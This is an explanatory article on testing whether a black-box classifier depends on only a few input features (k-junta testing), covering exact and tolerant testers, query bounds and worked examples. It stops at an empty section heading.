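# Testing whether a black-box model depends on only a few input features

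## What does it mean for a model to depend on few features?

A k-junta is a function whose output depends on at most k of its n input variables. The name comes from politics, where a junta is a small group that holds all the power. Junta testing is the problem of deciding whether an unknown function is a k-junta, or close to one, by evaluating it on a small number of inputs. It belongs to property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much one can tell about a very large object from a very small part of it.

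A trained classifier whose inputs and output are bits is a function f from n bits to one bit. For example, a credit model might take n yes-or-no entries from an application form (its features) and output approve or refuse. Someone outside the lender cannot see the model's weights or code, and can only submit applications and observe the outputs. With 100 features there are about 10^30 possible applications, so nobody can try them all.

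If three yes-or-no features determine a model's output, an auditor can write the model's entire behaviour as a table of eight rows, and a regulator can read every row. With a hundred such features, the table would be too long to read, and any short account of the model would leave something out. An interpretability researcher, who tries to explain what a trained model computes, can use the test to find out whether a short explanation exists before searching for one. Real models rarely follow a short rule without exception, so *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (Tal and Yuan, 2026) studies the more realistic question of whether k features explain the output in most cases.

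### Dependence and distance

Blais's encyclopedia entry *Testing Juntas* calls a function f a k-junta if there is a set J of at most k features such that any two inputs that agree on J receive the same output. This definition concerns only the function's behaviour, so a neural network may have nonzero weights on every input and still compute a 1-junta, because the other inputs' contributions cancel or never reach the decision threshold. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) extends the definition almost unchanged from bits to real-valued inputs, calling a feature influential if changing its value changes the output for at least one input.

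A feature counts as relevant if it affects the output on even one input, so a model can depend on many features that almost never matter. Suppose a model copies its first feature except when all the others are on, in which case it gives the opposite answer. This model depends on every feature, but with 41 features it departs from "copy the first" on fewer than one input in a trillion, and an auditor with a realistic number of tries would be very unlikely to notice. Blais, Canonne and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *Tolerant Junta Testing and the Connection to Submodular Optimization and Function Isomorphism* that a function can depend on all n variables and still be very close to a junta on a few of them. The number of relevant features is therefore a poor measure of how sparse a model is in practice.

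The distance between two functions f and g is the probability that f(x) ≠ g(x) when x is a uniformly random input, with each bit an independent fair coin flip. The distance from f to the k-juntas is its distance to the nearest one. If this distance is at most ε, f is ε-close to a k-junta; otherwise, f is ε-far from all of them. This distance never exceeds 1/2, because one of the two constant functions agrees with f on at least half the inputs. Some papers, including Tal and Yuan's, instead use the correlation with the nearest k-junta, which is 1 minus twice the distance. Uniform inputs are a convention that makes the mathematics tractable, and the same model can have a quite different distance under another input distribution.

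### A worked example

Let the model be

f(x) = x1 XOR (x2 AND x3 AND x4 AND x5),

with any number of further features that do nothing. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two parts is 1. So the model reports x1, unless features 2 to 5 are all on, and then it reports the opposite of x1.

Five features matter, so f is a 5-junta. To see how near it comes to smaller juntas, fix a set S of features and ask for the best rule that uses only S. For each setting of the features in S such a rule must commit to one answer. The best choice is whichever answer f gives more often across the remaining features, and the rule then errs on the minority. Nadimpalli and Patel (2024), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*, write this as a formula. Code the outputs as +1 and −1, let m(s) be the average output of f when the features in S have the setting s, and average the absolute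 value of m(s) over all settings:

distance from f to the juntas on S = 1/2 − 1/2 · average of |m(s)|.

If S = {x1}, then for each value of x1, f gives its usual answer on 15/16 of the inputs and the opposite on 1/16, so |m| = 15/16 − 1/16 = 7/8 and the distance is 1/2 − 7/16 = 1/16. If S also includes x2, x3 and x4, at least one of these three features is off in seven of their eight settings, so the answer cannot flip and |m| = 1. In the eighth setting all three are on and x5 decides whether the answer flips, so m = 0. The average of |m| is again 7/8, and the distance is again 1/16. Any other set that contains x1 and misses at least one of x2 to x5 gives the same distance. A set without x1 is useless, with a distance of 1/2, because both answers are equally likely in every setting when x1 is unknown.

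| k | Best rule on k features | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a constant answer | 1/2 |
| 1 | x1 | 1/16 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | still no better than x1 | 1/16 |
| 5 | f itself | 0 |

Because of the flat stretch in the middle, someone who builds a rule one feature at a time, and keeps a new feature only if it improves agreement with the model, will stop at x1 and never add the other four. Those four matter only in combination, and on one input in sixteen.

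### Exact and tolerant testers

A tester is a randomised algorithm that learns about f by making queries, each of which submits an input and observes the output. An adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers, while a non-adaptive tester fixes all its queries in advance. Nadimpalli and Patel note that non-adaptive testers are often preferable because they are simpler and run easily in parallel. For a deployed model, this means that all the inputs can be submitted in one batch. Researchers measure a tester's efficiency by the number of queries it makes, not by its computing time. Ideally, this number depends on k and the required precision but not on n.

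Sometimes the tester cannot choose the inputs. *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent* (Beretta, Harms and Koch, 2025) gives the example of medical records labelled with whether the patient has a certain disease. A researcher cannot make up a patient and check whether that patient is ill, so the researcher has only labelled samples, which are inputs drawn from a distribution the researcher does not control, each paired with its output. An auditor with access to a trained model can usually choose the inputs, because the model will produce an output for an invented applicant just as it does for a real one.

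An exact tester takes k and ε. With probability at least 2/3, it must accept any k-junta and reject any function that is ε-far from all k-juntas. The choice of 2/3 is conventional, since a modest number of repetitions and a majority vote can make errors as rare as desired. The tester may give either answer on functions that are not k-juntas but lie within ε of one.

With k = 1 and ε = 0.05, an exact tester must reject the example model because its distance is 1/16, or 0.0625, even though x1 alone gives the right answer on 94% of inputs. With ε = 0.1, the model falls into the zone without a guarantee, where a rejection shows only that the model is not perfectly a 1-junta and an acceptance shows only that it is not far from one. Blais and colleagues call this standard "somewhat brittle". This is a serious criticism for trained models, because auditors expect to find models that follow a sparse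 rule with a few exceptions, and the exact tester is not guaranteed to accept them.

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004) addressed this problem in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* by proposing a tolerant tester, which takes two thresholds, ε1 < ε2. It must accept every function within distance ε1 of some k-junta and reject every function at distance more than ε2 from all of them, again each with probability at least 2/3. With k = 1, ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 0.2, it must accept the example. Setting ε1 to 0 gives the exact tester. The tolerant tester still guarantees nothing for functions between the two thresholds, but the user can now choose where that range lies. According to Tal and Yuan, the exact problem is well understood, while the tolerant one appears much harder.

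Papers often motivate tolerance by referring to noise, which here means the set of inputs on which the model departs from a sparse rule. The word can mislead, because the definitions treat f as a fixed function that always returns the same output for the same input. A system that samples its answers at random fits the definitions only once someone fixes the random seed or takes the most frequent answer as the output. The departures also need not look random. In the example they are perfectly regular, since the decision reverses whenever four particular features are on. A security auditor might well call this a trigger, but a tolerant tester with k = 1 treats it as noise of size 1/16.

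### Why tolerant testing amounts to measuring a distance

A tolerant tester answers yes or no. An auditor might prefer an estimate of the distance from the model to the nearest k-junta, with a stated margin of error. Parnas and colleagues also defined this task, which they called distance approximation, and related it to tolerant testing. *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* (Ron, 2025) explains why the two tasks are nearly the same.

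A procedure that estimates a function's distance to the nearest k-junta to within a chosen δ can also be used to test with thresholds ε1 and ε2. The test sets δ = (ε2 − ε1)/2 and accepts if the estimate is at most ε1 + δ. If the function is within ε1 of a k-junta, the estimate is at most ε1 + δ, so the test accepts. If the function is more than ε2 from every k-junta, the estimate is above ε2 − δ, which equals ε1 + δ, so the test rejects.

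Conversely, a tolerant tester can be used to estimate the distance by search. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and runs the tester with thresholds 1/3 and 2/3. If the tester accepts, the distance is at most 2/3, and if it rejects, the distance is above 1/3, so either result rules out a third of the interval. The search repeats this on the remaining interval, with thresholds a third and two thirds of the way along, until the interval has length at most 2δ, and then returns the midpoint. Each round needs a few repetitions of the tester to keep the risk of error small. Ron puts the total overhead at a factor of roughly log(1/δ).

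In the example with k = 1, a tester that meets its guarantee must accept in each of the first five rounds, which shrinks the interval to between 0 and about 0.13. In the sixth round, the thresholds are about 0.044 and 0.088. The true distance, 0.0625, lies between them, so the tester may accept or reject. Accepting narrows the interval to between 0 and about 0.088, while rejecting narrows it to between about 0.044 and 0.13, and both intervals contain the true distance.

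The argument assumes a tester that works for every pair ε1 < ε2, however close. Many tolerant testers require a wider gap, such as ε2 being a fixed multiple of ε1, and the search then gives a rougher estimate. Still, the equivalence means that if near-sparsity is hard to measure precisely, it is also hard to test for, and vice versa. Blais lists the number of queries needed for distance approximation as an open problem, and gives feature selection as the reason to solve it.

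### Testing, finding and learning

Testing, feature selection and learning are separate tasks. Testing whether f depends on few features returns accept or reject, without identifying the features. Feature selection assumes that f is a k-junta and returns a set of k features on which some junta comes within ε of f, without describing how f uses them. Learning returns a function that approximates f.

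Learning which features a model depends on takes more queries as the total number of features, n, grows. With n = 1000 and k = 5 relevant features, there are about 8 trillion candidate sets. Each query returns one bit, so finding the right set takes about 43 queries even if every answer rules out half the remaining candidates. Learning the model also requires filling in a table of 32 entries, one for each setting of the five features, and the table doubles in size each time k increases by one. Testing only has to return a yes or no, so this counting argument doesn't force the number of queries to grow with n.

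The definition of feature selection also allows answers that include irrelevant features. If the procedure is asked for five features of the example with ε = 0.1, it can correctly return x1 and four features that do nothing, because a function of x1 alone is within 1/16 of the model. It must return the true five only when ε is below 1/16.

Learning is the strongest of the tasks because a good learner yields a tester. The learner proposes a k-junta h, and the tester compares h with the model on fresh random inputs. If the model is a k-junta, the two nearly always agree. If the model is far from every k-junta, it is far from h, so they disagree often enough for the tester to detect it. Ron notes that a learner that can find the junta nearest to an arbitrary function yields a tolerant tester in the same way. Feature selection does not yield a tester this way, because it returns a set of features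 rather than a function to compare with the model. An auditor who can query the model can hold the proposed features fixed, change all the others and check whether the output changes. An auditor who has only labelled samples must wait until two of them happen to match on the proposed features. Beretta and colleagues remark that testing and feature selection do not easily reduce to each other, but they prove that both need the same number of labelled samples, up to a constant factor.

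An intermediate task is to count the features that matter without naming them. Blais describes doing this by running an exact tester with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it accepts. On the example with ε = 0.05, a tester that makes no errors rejects at 1, 2 and 4 and accepts at 8, which is less than twice the true count of five. With ε = 0.1, it may stop at 1.

Juntas were studied in learning before they were studied in testing. Avrim Blum and his co-workers introduced them in the 1990s as a model of learning when most of the available attributes are irrelevant. Blum's *Open problem* shows that learning is much easier when the learner can choose its inputs. He knew of no fast method that used only random examples, and he offered 1,000 dollars for a polynomial-time algorithm that learns functions of log n relevant variables. With queries, he called the task easy and a good homework question.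 The learner takes two inputs on which the model gives different answers and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time. At some step the output flips, and the feature just changed is relevant. The learner then fixes that feature at each of its values in turn and repeats the process. In the example, this walk soon finds x1. With x1 fixed, a few dozen random inputs will almost certainly include one where features 2 to 5 are all on, and a walk from there to an ordinary input finds one of those four.

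Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone turned such ideas into a learner that finds the k features with about k log n queries and then fills in the table of 2^k answers. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron showed in general how to turn a learner into a tester. Combining the two results gave a first junta tester, but the number of queries it needed still grew with n. In 2004, Fischer, Kindler, Ron, Safra and Samorodnitsky gave a tester whose number of queries does not depend on n. When n is large enough, it needs fewer one-bit answers than the number of bits it would take to write down which features the model uses.

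## How can a tester confirm sparsity without finding the features?

A tester can show that a model is not a k-junta by showing that more than k features matter, without identifying them. It can divide the features into non-overlapping groups and show that more than k of the groups affect the output. Each of those groups must contain at least one relevant feature. If a long enough search finds at most k such groups, the model is probably close to a k-junta.

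### From a changed output to a relevant feature

When a model gives different outputs on two inputs, binary search can find a relevant feature much faster than changing the differing features one at a time, as in Blum's homework exercise. The tester copies half of the differing features from the second input into the first and queries this hybrid. If the hybrid's output differs from the first input's, the copied half contains a relevant feature. If the two outputs match, the hybrid's output differs from the second input's, so the other half contains one. Either way, the tester now has two inputs that give different outputs but differ in half as many features. Repeating this step until one feature remains takes about 10 queries for 1,000 differing features and 20 for a million.

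To look for another relevant feature, the tester draws a random input, keeps the values of the features it has already found and redraws all the others. The probability that redrawing changes the model's output is the re-randomisation disagreement of the redrawn features. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, calls this probability the influence of the set of redrawn features, though several other papers use "influence" for twice the probability.

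The disagreement is zero if the features found so far determine the output, and at least ε if the model is ε-far from every k-junta and the tester has found at most k features. To prove the second claim, let p be the fraction of inputs with given values of the found features on which the best rule using only those features errs. Two random inputs with those values get different outputs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least p because p is at most 1/2. Averaged over all values of the found features, the disagreement is at least the best rule's overall error, which is at least ε because the rule uses at most k features.

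So each redraw has a chance of at least ε of exposing another relevant feature. On average, (k + 1)/ε redraws are enough to find k + 1 of them, and each find takes one binary search. Blais's encyclopedia entry gives the total as O(k log n + k/ε) queries, where O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of". The method is Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone's learner without its last stage, which fills in the table of 2^k answers. The tester only checks whether the features it has not found can still change the output.

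### Grouping features into blocks

The log n in this number of queries comes from the searches, because each one identifies one of n features. Random grouping, which Fischer and his co-authors introduced in 2004, removes it. Before making any queries, the tester assigns each feature at random to one of s blocks, where s depends on k and ε but not on n. The hybrids then copy whole blocks, and each search stops when it has narrowed the change down to one block, after about log s queries.

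A true k-junta still passes when features are grouped into blocks, since its k relevant features occupy at most k blocks. But grouping can make a dense model look sparse, because two relevant features in the same block count as one. With only k blocks, every model would pass. The tester's guarantee therefore depends on proving that a function far from every k-junta remains, after a random grouping, far from every function that depends on only k blocks.

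If the function has only a few relevant features, the tester just needs enough blocks to make it unlikely that any two of those features share one. But a function can also be far from every k-junta because thousands of features each have a slight effect, as in a majority vote among 10,000 features. If there are more relevant features than blocks, some must share a block, and the proof has to show that no k blocks account for nearly all of the function's behaviour.

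Blais's proof splits the function into a sum of parts, one for each set of features, where each part captures the joint effect of exactly that set. The parts' weights add up to 1, and the re-randomisation disagreement of a set of features is the total weight of the parts that involve any of them. Parts that involve more than 2k features rarely fit inside k random blocks, so those that do fit have total weight at most ε/4. Among the smaller parts, only a limited number of features can have a large effect, and a fine enough grouping puts each of these strong features in its own block. Any k blocks then hold at most k strong features. Because the function is ε-far from depending on only k features, the parts that involve any feature besides these strong ones have total weight at least ε. The weak features are spread so evenly over the blocks that the smaller parts involving them contribute at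 most another ε/4 inside any k blocks. The parts that involve features outside the k blocks therefore have total weight at least ε − ε/4 − ε/4 = ε/2. With probability at least 5/6 over the random grouping, this holds for every choice of k blocks at once.

The proof uses 10^20 · k^9/ε^5 blocks. According to the encyclopedia entry, a later paper proved by a combinatorial argument that a number of blocks proportional to k² is enough. Keeping k + 1 randomly placed features in separate blocks takes about that many.

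### Blais's tester

The 2009 tester combines the search and the grouping:

1. Assign each feature at random to one of the s blocks, and start with an empty list of found blocks.
2. Draw two random inputs that agree on every feature in the found blocks and are independent elsewhere. Query both.
3. If the outputs differ, use binary search over the remaining blocks to find one that contains a relevant feature, and add it to the list.
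4. If the list now has more than k blocks, reject.
5. Otherwise go back to step 2. After 12(k + 1)/ε rounds without a rejection, accept.

The tester never rejects a true k-junta. Each block on its list comes with two inputs that differ only inside that block but produce different outputs, so the block contains a relevant feature. A list of k + 1 blocks therefore proves that the model has at least k + 1 relevant features. An auditor who rejects a model can share these pairs of inputs, and anyone with access to the model can check them. Acceptance comes with no such proof, because it means only that a long search found no more blocks with a relevant feature.

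The tester can fail only by accepting a model that is ε-far from every k-junta. With probability at most 1/6, grouping the features into blocks hides too much of the model's dependence on them. Otherwise, each round has at least an ε/2 chance of finding another block that the model depends on, so finding k + 1 blocks takes at most 2(k + 1)/ε rounds on average. The tester runs for six times that many rounds, which keeps the chance of finding too few blocks to at most 1/6. The total chance of failure is therefore at most the permitted 1/3.

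The rounds use at most 24(k + 1)/ε queries and the searches use about (k + 1) log s, for a total of O(k log k + k/ε). Blais proves the same bound when the features and the output can take any finite number of values, and for any input distribution in which the features are independent, but correlated features require other methods.

Grouping features into blocks makes the number of queries independent of n, but it saves few queries on models of ordinary size. With k = 5, ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, a test without blocks needs 360 rounds, or 720 queries, to keep the risk of error below 1/3, and six searches among single features add about 60 queries. With Blais's constants, the grouped version runs for 1,440 rounds and uses about 6 × 10^32 blocks, so almost every feature has its own block. The grouping then has no benefit, and the extra rounds roughly quadruple the number of queries. Even for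 an image classifier with a million inputs, finding exactly which six features are responsible would take only about 120 queries. The k/ε term, which covers the queries needed for evidence that no other features matter, is usually larger.

### A trace with k = 2

Let the model have 16 features and output 1 if at least two of features 2, 7 and 11 are on. The best rule on any two features is wrong on a quarter of all inputs, so with k = 2 and ε = 0.2 the tester must reject. For readability, suppose there are only eight blocks and the random assignment gives

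A = {1, 8}, B = {2, 5}, C = {3, 13}, D = {4, 7, 10}, E = {14}, F = {6, 11}, G = {9, 16}, H = {12, 15}.

The table below gives an example run. It shows only the values of features 2, 7 and 11, in that order, though the tester does not know that these are the relevant ones.

| Round | First input | Output | Second input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | search finds B |
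| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | search finds F |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | search finds D, reject |

In round 1 the outputs differ, so the tester begins the search by copying blocks A to D from the second input into the first. Features 2 and 7 are now both off and the output is 0, so the change lies somewhere in A to D. Copying only A and B turns off feature 2 alone, and the output is again 0. Copying only A leaves the output at 1. The output therefore changes when B is copied, so the tester adds B to the list.

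From round 2 onwards, both inputs agree on features 2 and 5. The tester learns nothing from round 2 because the inputs differ on two relevant features and the two changes cancel. In round 3, it finds F. In round 4, both inputs also agree on features 6 and 11, and the tester can discover feature 7 only if features 2 and 11 have opposite values, since otherwise feature 7 doesn't affect the output. They do have opposite values, so the tester finds D, its third block, and rejects after 17 queries. It still cannot tell whether feature 2 or feature 5 is the relevant one in B.

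If the model were instead "feature 2 AND feature 11", the tester would soon find B and F. After that, no pair of inputs could give different outputs, so the tester would run all 180 rounds before accepting. The tester can reject early, but it always completes every round before accepting.

Eight blocks would be too few in practice. There is a 34% chance that at least two of the three relevant features share a block, in which case the tester would always accept the majority rule. With 100 blocks, this chance falls to 3%.

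The tester also counts a block as relevant no matter how rarely it affects the model's output. In the earlier five-feature example, with k = 1 and ε = 0.05, it finds a second relevant block after about ten rounds on average and rejects.

### How few queries are enough?

The case k = 1 came first. *Testing Juntas (draft)*, a survey by Blais (2010), describes a test by Parnas, Ron and Samorodnitsky for functions that copy a single feature. The test checks that the output is an XOR of some of the features and that switching a feature on never turns the output off. Apart from the function that is always 0, only functions that copy a single feature have both properties. The test takes O(1/ε) queries, but the method does not extend to larger k.

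The simplest tester of Fischer and his co-authors divides the features into about k² blocks, redraws each block separately many times, and accepts if at most k blocks ever change the output. If a function is far from every k-junta, the analysis guarantees only that at least k + 1 blocks each change the output with probability about ε/k² when redrawn. The tester must therefore redraw each of the k² blocks about k²/ε times, for a total of about k⁴/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors. Fischer's group reduced this to about k²/ε by redrawing well-chosen combinations of blocks. In 2008 Blais reduced it to about k^(3/2)/ε with one procedure for functions with k + 1 strong features and another for functions with many weak ones. His 2009 tester needs fewer queries because it redraws together all the blocks not yet found to affect the output, so each round has a chance of ε/2, rather than ε/k², of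 changing the output.

Chockler and Gutfreund proved that even adaptive testers need a number of queries proportional to k, according to *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* (Chen, Servedio and colleagues, 2017). The proof compares two kinds of random function on k + 1 features. The first assigns an independent coin flip to each of the 2^(k+1) settings, and almost certainly differs from every k-junta on at least about 1/4 of them. The second ignores one secretly chosen feature and is therefore a k-junta. The answers from both kinds look like independent coin flips until the tester queries two settings that differ only in the secret feature. To check every feature, the tester needs such a pair for each of the k + 1 features. If each pair is drawn as a link between two queries, with one link per feature, the links cannot form a loop, because a path that returns to its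 starting point must change each feature an even number of times. So q queries can check at most q − 1 features, and a tester that makes far fewer than k queries will probably miss the secret one.

*Property Testing Lower Bounds Via Communication Complexity* (2011) proves the same bound differently, by turning a tester into a conversation between two people. Each holds a string of n bits, and together they must find out whether the strings differ in k places or in k + 2. The function to be tested is the XOR of the features at the places where the strings differ. If there are k such places, the function is a k-junta. If there are k + 2, it is at distance 1/2 from every k-junta, because a function that ignores even one feature of an XOR agrees with it on only half of all inputs. Neither person knows the function, but they can answer any query to it together. Each computes the XOR of the features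 marked with a 1 in their own string and sends the resulting bit. When they XOR the two bits, the features marked in both strings cancel. A tester that makes q queries therefore lets them solve the problem by exchanging 2q bits.

In *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences* (2018), Sağlam proved that the conversation needs at least a constant multiple of k log k bits when n is large compared with k². He states the resulting bound for testing whether a function is an XOR of at most k features, and notes that similar bounds follow for k-juntas and decision trees of size k. Blais's 2009 tester is therefore optimal up to a constant factor for any fixed ε.

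Binary search is adaptive, so an auditor who must submit all queries in one batch cannot use it. Blais's 2008 tester works in one batch and uses about k^(3/2)/ε queries, which Chen and colleagues proved is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. When ε is fixed, this is roughly √k times as many queries as an adaptive tester needs.

Their proof builds functions in which a hidden set of "addressing" features selects one of a huge number of small random functions, whose value is the output. Two queries that differ in more than a few features almost always have different addresses, so comparing their answers gives no information about the other features. Pairs that differ in only a few features select the same small function but rarely differ in a feature relevant to it. To reject, the tester must detect that the pool of other relevant features is slightly too large. This means checking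 about n features with about √n/ε queries each, where n is proportional to k in the construction. An adaptive tester such as Blais's can find addressing features early and then keep them fixed, which lets it compare answers from the same small function.

### Testing whether the rule is also simple

A model can depend on few features and still be hard to explain. A junta tester that allows ten binary features accepts a model whose outputs form a 1,024-row table with no pattern, as well as one that follows a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about single features).

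*Testing for Concise Representations* (Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues, 2007) showed how to test for the simple rule as well, without learning which features it uses. The method, called testing by implicit learning, starts like a junta test by grouping the features into blocks and finding the blocks that affect the output. The tester then draws a random input and works out the value of the hidden relevant feature in each of these blocks. For block B in the trace, suppose the input has feature 2 on and feature 5 off. The tester repeatedly redraws only the features of B that are off, and the output never changes. It then redraws only those that are on, and the output sometimes changes, so the hidden feature must be on. If redrawing either group could change the output, the block would contain two relevant features and the tester would reject.

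Doing this for every block reduces the long input to a few bits, one for each hidden feature. The tester labels these bits with the model's output. After collecting enough of these short examples, it searches through all small decision trees over unnamed features and accepts if one fits every example. The tester doesn't need to know which features the bits represent, because renaming the features of a small tree gives another small tree. The search requires no further queries, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

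The method also covers some rules that are not strictly juntas. For example, a rule might refuse an application if any of several conditions holds, where each condition requires certain features to have certain values. A condition on t features holds for a uniformly random input with probability 2^-t, so long conditions almost never apply. With ten conditions, dropping every condition on more than ten features changes the output on fewer than 1% of inputs and leaves a rule on at most 100 features. This argument depends on uniform inputs, because real applications might often satisfy a long condition.

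For decision trees of size s, Diakonikolas and colleagues needed about s⁴/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to Blais's encyclopedia entry, Chakraborty and co-authors reduced this to about s/ε², and Bshouty (2019) reached about s/ε in *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations*. Bshouty's tester can set the hidden features as well as read them. If only one feature in a block matters, switching the whole block on or off controls that feature, whichever it is, so the tester can query the short rule directly on any setting of the hidden features. It checks that each block acts through a single feature by comparing the short rule with the model on ordinary random inputs, reading the hidden values each time.

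These readings take many queries, because each random input needs a separate reading for each of up to k blocks, and the comparison needs about 1/ε inputs. Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold*, avoid most of them. They draw only about log(1/ε) random inputs and read the hidden values in those. They produce the remaining inputs by XORing the drawn ones, feature by feature. The hidden values of each new input are the XOR of values they already know, so they need no further readings.

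This gives a tester for k-juntas with O(k · 2^k + 1/ε) queries. When ε is small enough, the bound becomes O(1/ε), which doesn't depend on k. No tester can improve on 1/ε by more than a constant factor, because a model may break a sparse rule on only an ε fraction of inputs, and the tester has to query one of those inputs to detect it. Leaving constants aside, for k = 5 and ε = 0.001 the new formula gives 1,160, compared with 5,000 for the k/ε term in Blais's bound. For k = 20, the new formula is lower only when ε is below about one in a million.

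## How can near-sparsity be measured with queries?

Blais's 2009 tester rejects the running example with k = 1 because it counts every block that can change the output, however rarely. Once it has found x1, it redraws the other features, and the output changes when exactly one of the two inputs has features 2 to 5 all on. This happens with probability 2 · 1/16 · 15/16 = 15/128, or about 0.117. Thirty such pairs reveal a second relevant feature about 98% of the time, even though x1 alone predicts 15/16 of the outputs.

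Raising ε doesn't help, because it only shortens the search. With ε = 0.2, the tester runs for 120 rounds instead of 480, but the chance that it finds no second feature is still below one in a million.

Exact testers tolerate very rare exceptions. Suppose each query, taken on its own, is a uniformly random input, and the model differs from some k-junta on a fraction ε1 of inputs. Then q queries hit an exception with probability at most q · ε1. With 300 queries, exceptions on one input in 3,000 change the verdict at most 10% of the time. Blais and colleagues note that Diakonikolas's group used this argument to show that one of the early testers has some tolerance, but this tolerance shrinks as a power of ε/k. The example has exceptions on one input in 16, so a tester has to measure how often exceptions occur to accept it reliably.

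### The distance for a fixed set of features

Suppose first that an auditor already has a candidate set S of features. For each setting of the features in S, let p be the share of completions (ways of filling in the other features) on which the model gives its less common answer. The best rule that uses only S is wrong on exactly these completions, so its distance from the model is the average of p over all settings of S.

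With outputs coded as +1 and −1, the average output at a setting is 1 − 2p or its negative, which leads to the formula from the first section:

distance from f to the juntas on S = 1/2 − 1/2 · E|E[f given x_S]|.

The inner average runs over the features outside S and the outer one over the settings of S.

An auditor can estimate this by drawing a random setting of S, completing it many times, averaging the outputs, and repeating for other settings. Using too few completions makes the model look sparser than it is. With a single completion, the average is always +1 or −1, so every model appears to depend only on S. With 100 completions, a setting where the two answers are equally common gives an average with an absolute value of about 0.08 instead of 0, which makes the distance at that setting look 0.04 too small. In the worst case, reducing the error to δ takes on the order of 1/δ² completions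 at each of about 1/δ² settings, which is 100 million queries for δ = 0.01.

### A cheaper measure

The re-randomisation disagreement of the features outside S needs only two completions per setting. They give different outputs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least p, as in the analysis of the exact tester. It is also at most 2p, so

p ≤ 2p(1 − p) ≤ 2p.

The disagreement therefore lies between the distance and twice the distance.

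In the example with S = {x1}, p is 1/16 at both settings. The distance is 1/16, or 8/128, and the disagreement is 15/128, just below the upper limit of 16/128. If S also contains x2, x3 and x4, then p is 0 at seven-eighths of the settings and 1/2 at the rest. The distance is still 1/16, but the disagreement is 1/8 · 1/2 = 1/16, which is the lower limit. Adding the three features nearly halves the disagreement because the same errors fall in fewer settings, but it doesn't make a better rule possible.

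For S = {x1}, a thousand pairs are usually enough to estimate the disagreement to within 0.02 of its true value, 0.117, so an auditor can conclude that the distance lies between about 0.05 and 0.14. Tal and Yuan give a sharper version of the two limits in terms of the model's correlation with the best rule on S. If the disagreement is D, the correlation is at least 1 − 2D and at most √(1 − 2D). For S = {x1}, the upper limit is √(49/64) = 7/8, which equals the correlation of x1 with the model. For the set of four features, the correlation equals the lower limit, which is also 7/8.

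Even these sharper limits leave a range of possible distances, such as 1/4 to 3/8 when D is 3/8. The disagreement alone is therefore not enough to test with thresholds that are close together, such as ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 0.14. A model with p = 0.1 at every setting has distance 0.1 and should pass, and its disagreement is 0.18. A model with p = 1/2 at 30% of the settings and 0 elsewhere has distance 0.15 and should fail, but its disagreement is lower, at 0.15, so any cut-off that accepts the first model also accepts the second.

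### Searching over sets of blocks

An auditor who doesn't know which S to use could try every set of k features, using the same queries for all of them. The number of queries would still grow with log n, because the estimates would have to be reliable for every set at once.

Blais and colleagues remove the dependence on n by grouping the features at random into 24k² blocks. They then search over sets of k blocks, keeping the features in those blocks fixed and redrawing the rest. If the model is within ε1 of a k-junta, the junta's features lie in at most k blocks. When those blocks are kept, the output can change only if the model differs from the junta on one of the two inputs, so the disagreement is at most 2ε1. If the model is more than ε2 from every k-junta, the grouping usually leaves a disagreement above ε2/2 for every choice of k blocks, as it does for the exact tester. The two cases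 can therefore be distinguished whenever ε2 is more than four times ε1.

For k = 5, there are 600 blocks and about 640 billion ways to choose five of them. If an exhaustive search makes fresh queries for each choice, the number of queries grows roughly like k^k.

To search faster, Blais and colleagues use the fact that the disagreement is submodular: adding a block to the set being redrawn raises the disagreement by less when the set is already large, because the larger set already accounts for more of the joint effects that involve the new block. Algorithms can minimise a submodular function over all sets in polynomial time, but the minimum is useless here because redrawing nothing gives a disagreement of zero. Requiring the search to redraw all but k blocks would fix this, but even approximate minimisation is hard under that constraint.

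Blais and colleagues replace the size limit with a price. Let ε now stand for a target level of disagreement. The search minimises

disagreement + (ε/k) · (number of blocks kept).

If some choice of k blocks leaves a disagreement of at most ε, its total cost is at most 2ε. If instead every choice of up to 2k blocks leaves a disagreement above 2ε, then every choice of any size costs more than 2ε, because the block prices alone exceed 2ε when more than 2k blocks are kept. Comparing the minimum cost with 2ε therefore separates the two cases.

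The penalty weakens the guarantee for models that need between k and 2k features. With k = 3, keeping the blocks that hold the example's five features leaves no disagreement and adds a penalty of 5ε/3, so the search accepts the model at any ε, although every rule on three features errs on at least 1/16 of inputs. The tester in the journal version therefore must accept models within ε/10 of a k-junta but must reject only those more than ε from every 2k-junta. The 2016 version had ε/16 in place of ε/10 and 4k in place of 2k. Blais and colleagues argue that the factor of two matters little in practice, since cutting thousands of features to 2k is already a large gain, and anyone who looks for the right k by repeated doubling loses a constant factor anyway.

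To find the minimum, Blais and colleagues give each block a number between 0 and 1. A random threshold picks out the blocks whose numbers reach it, and the function being minimized is averaged over the sets picked out this way. This average, called the Lovász extension, is convex, so an algorithm can approach the minimum by repeatedly cutting away regions that cannot contain it. The cuts remain valid when the tester only has estimates of the disagreement, but their analysis requires each estimate to be accurate to within about ε²/k^10. Each estimate then takes about k^20/ε^4 pairs, and the search uses about k^4 estimates. Their bound is roughly k^24/ε^4 + k^28 queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is polynomial, but for k = 5 and ε = 0.05 it comes to about 10^22 before constants.

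### Trading tolerance for queries

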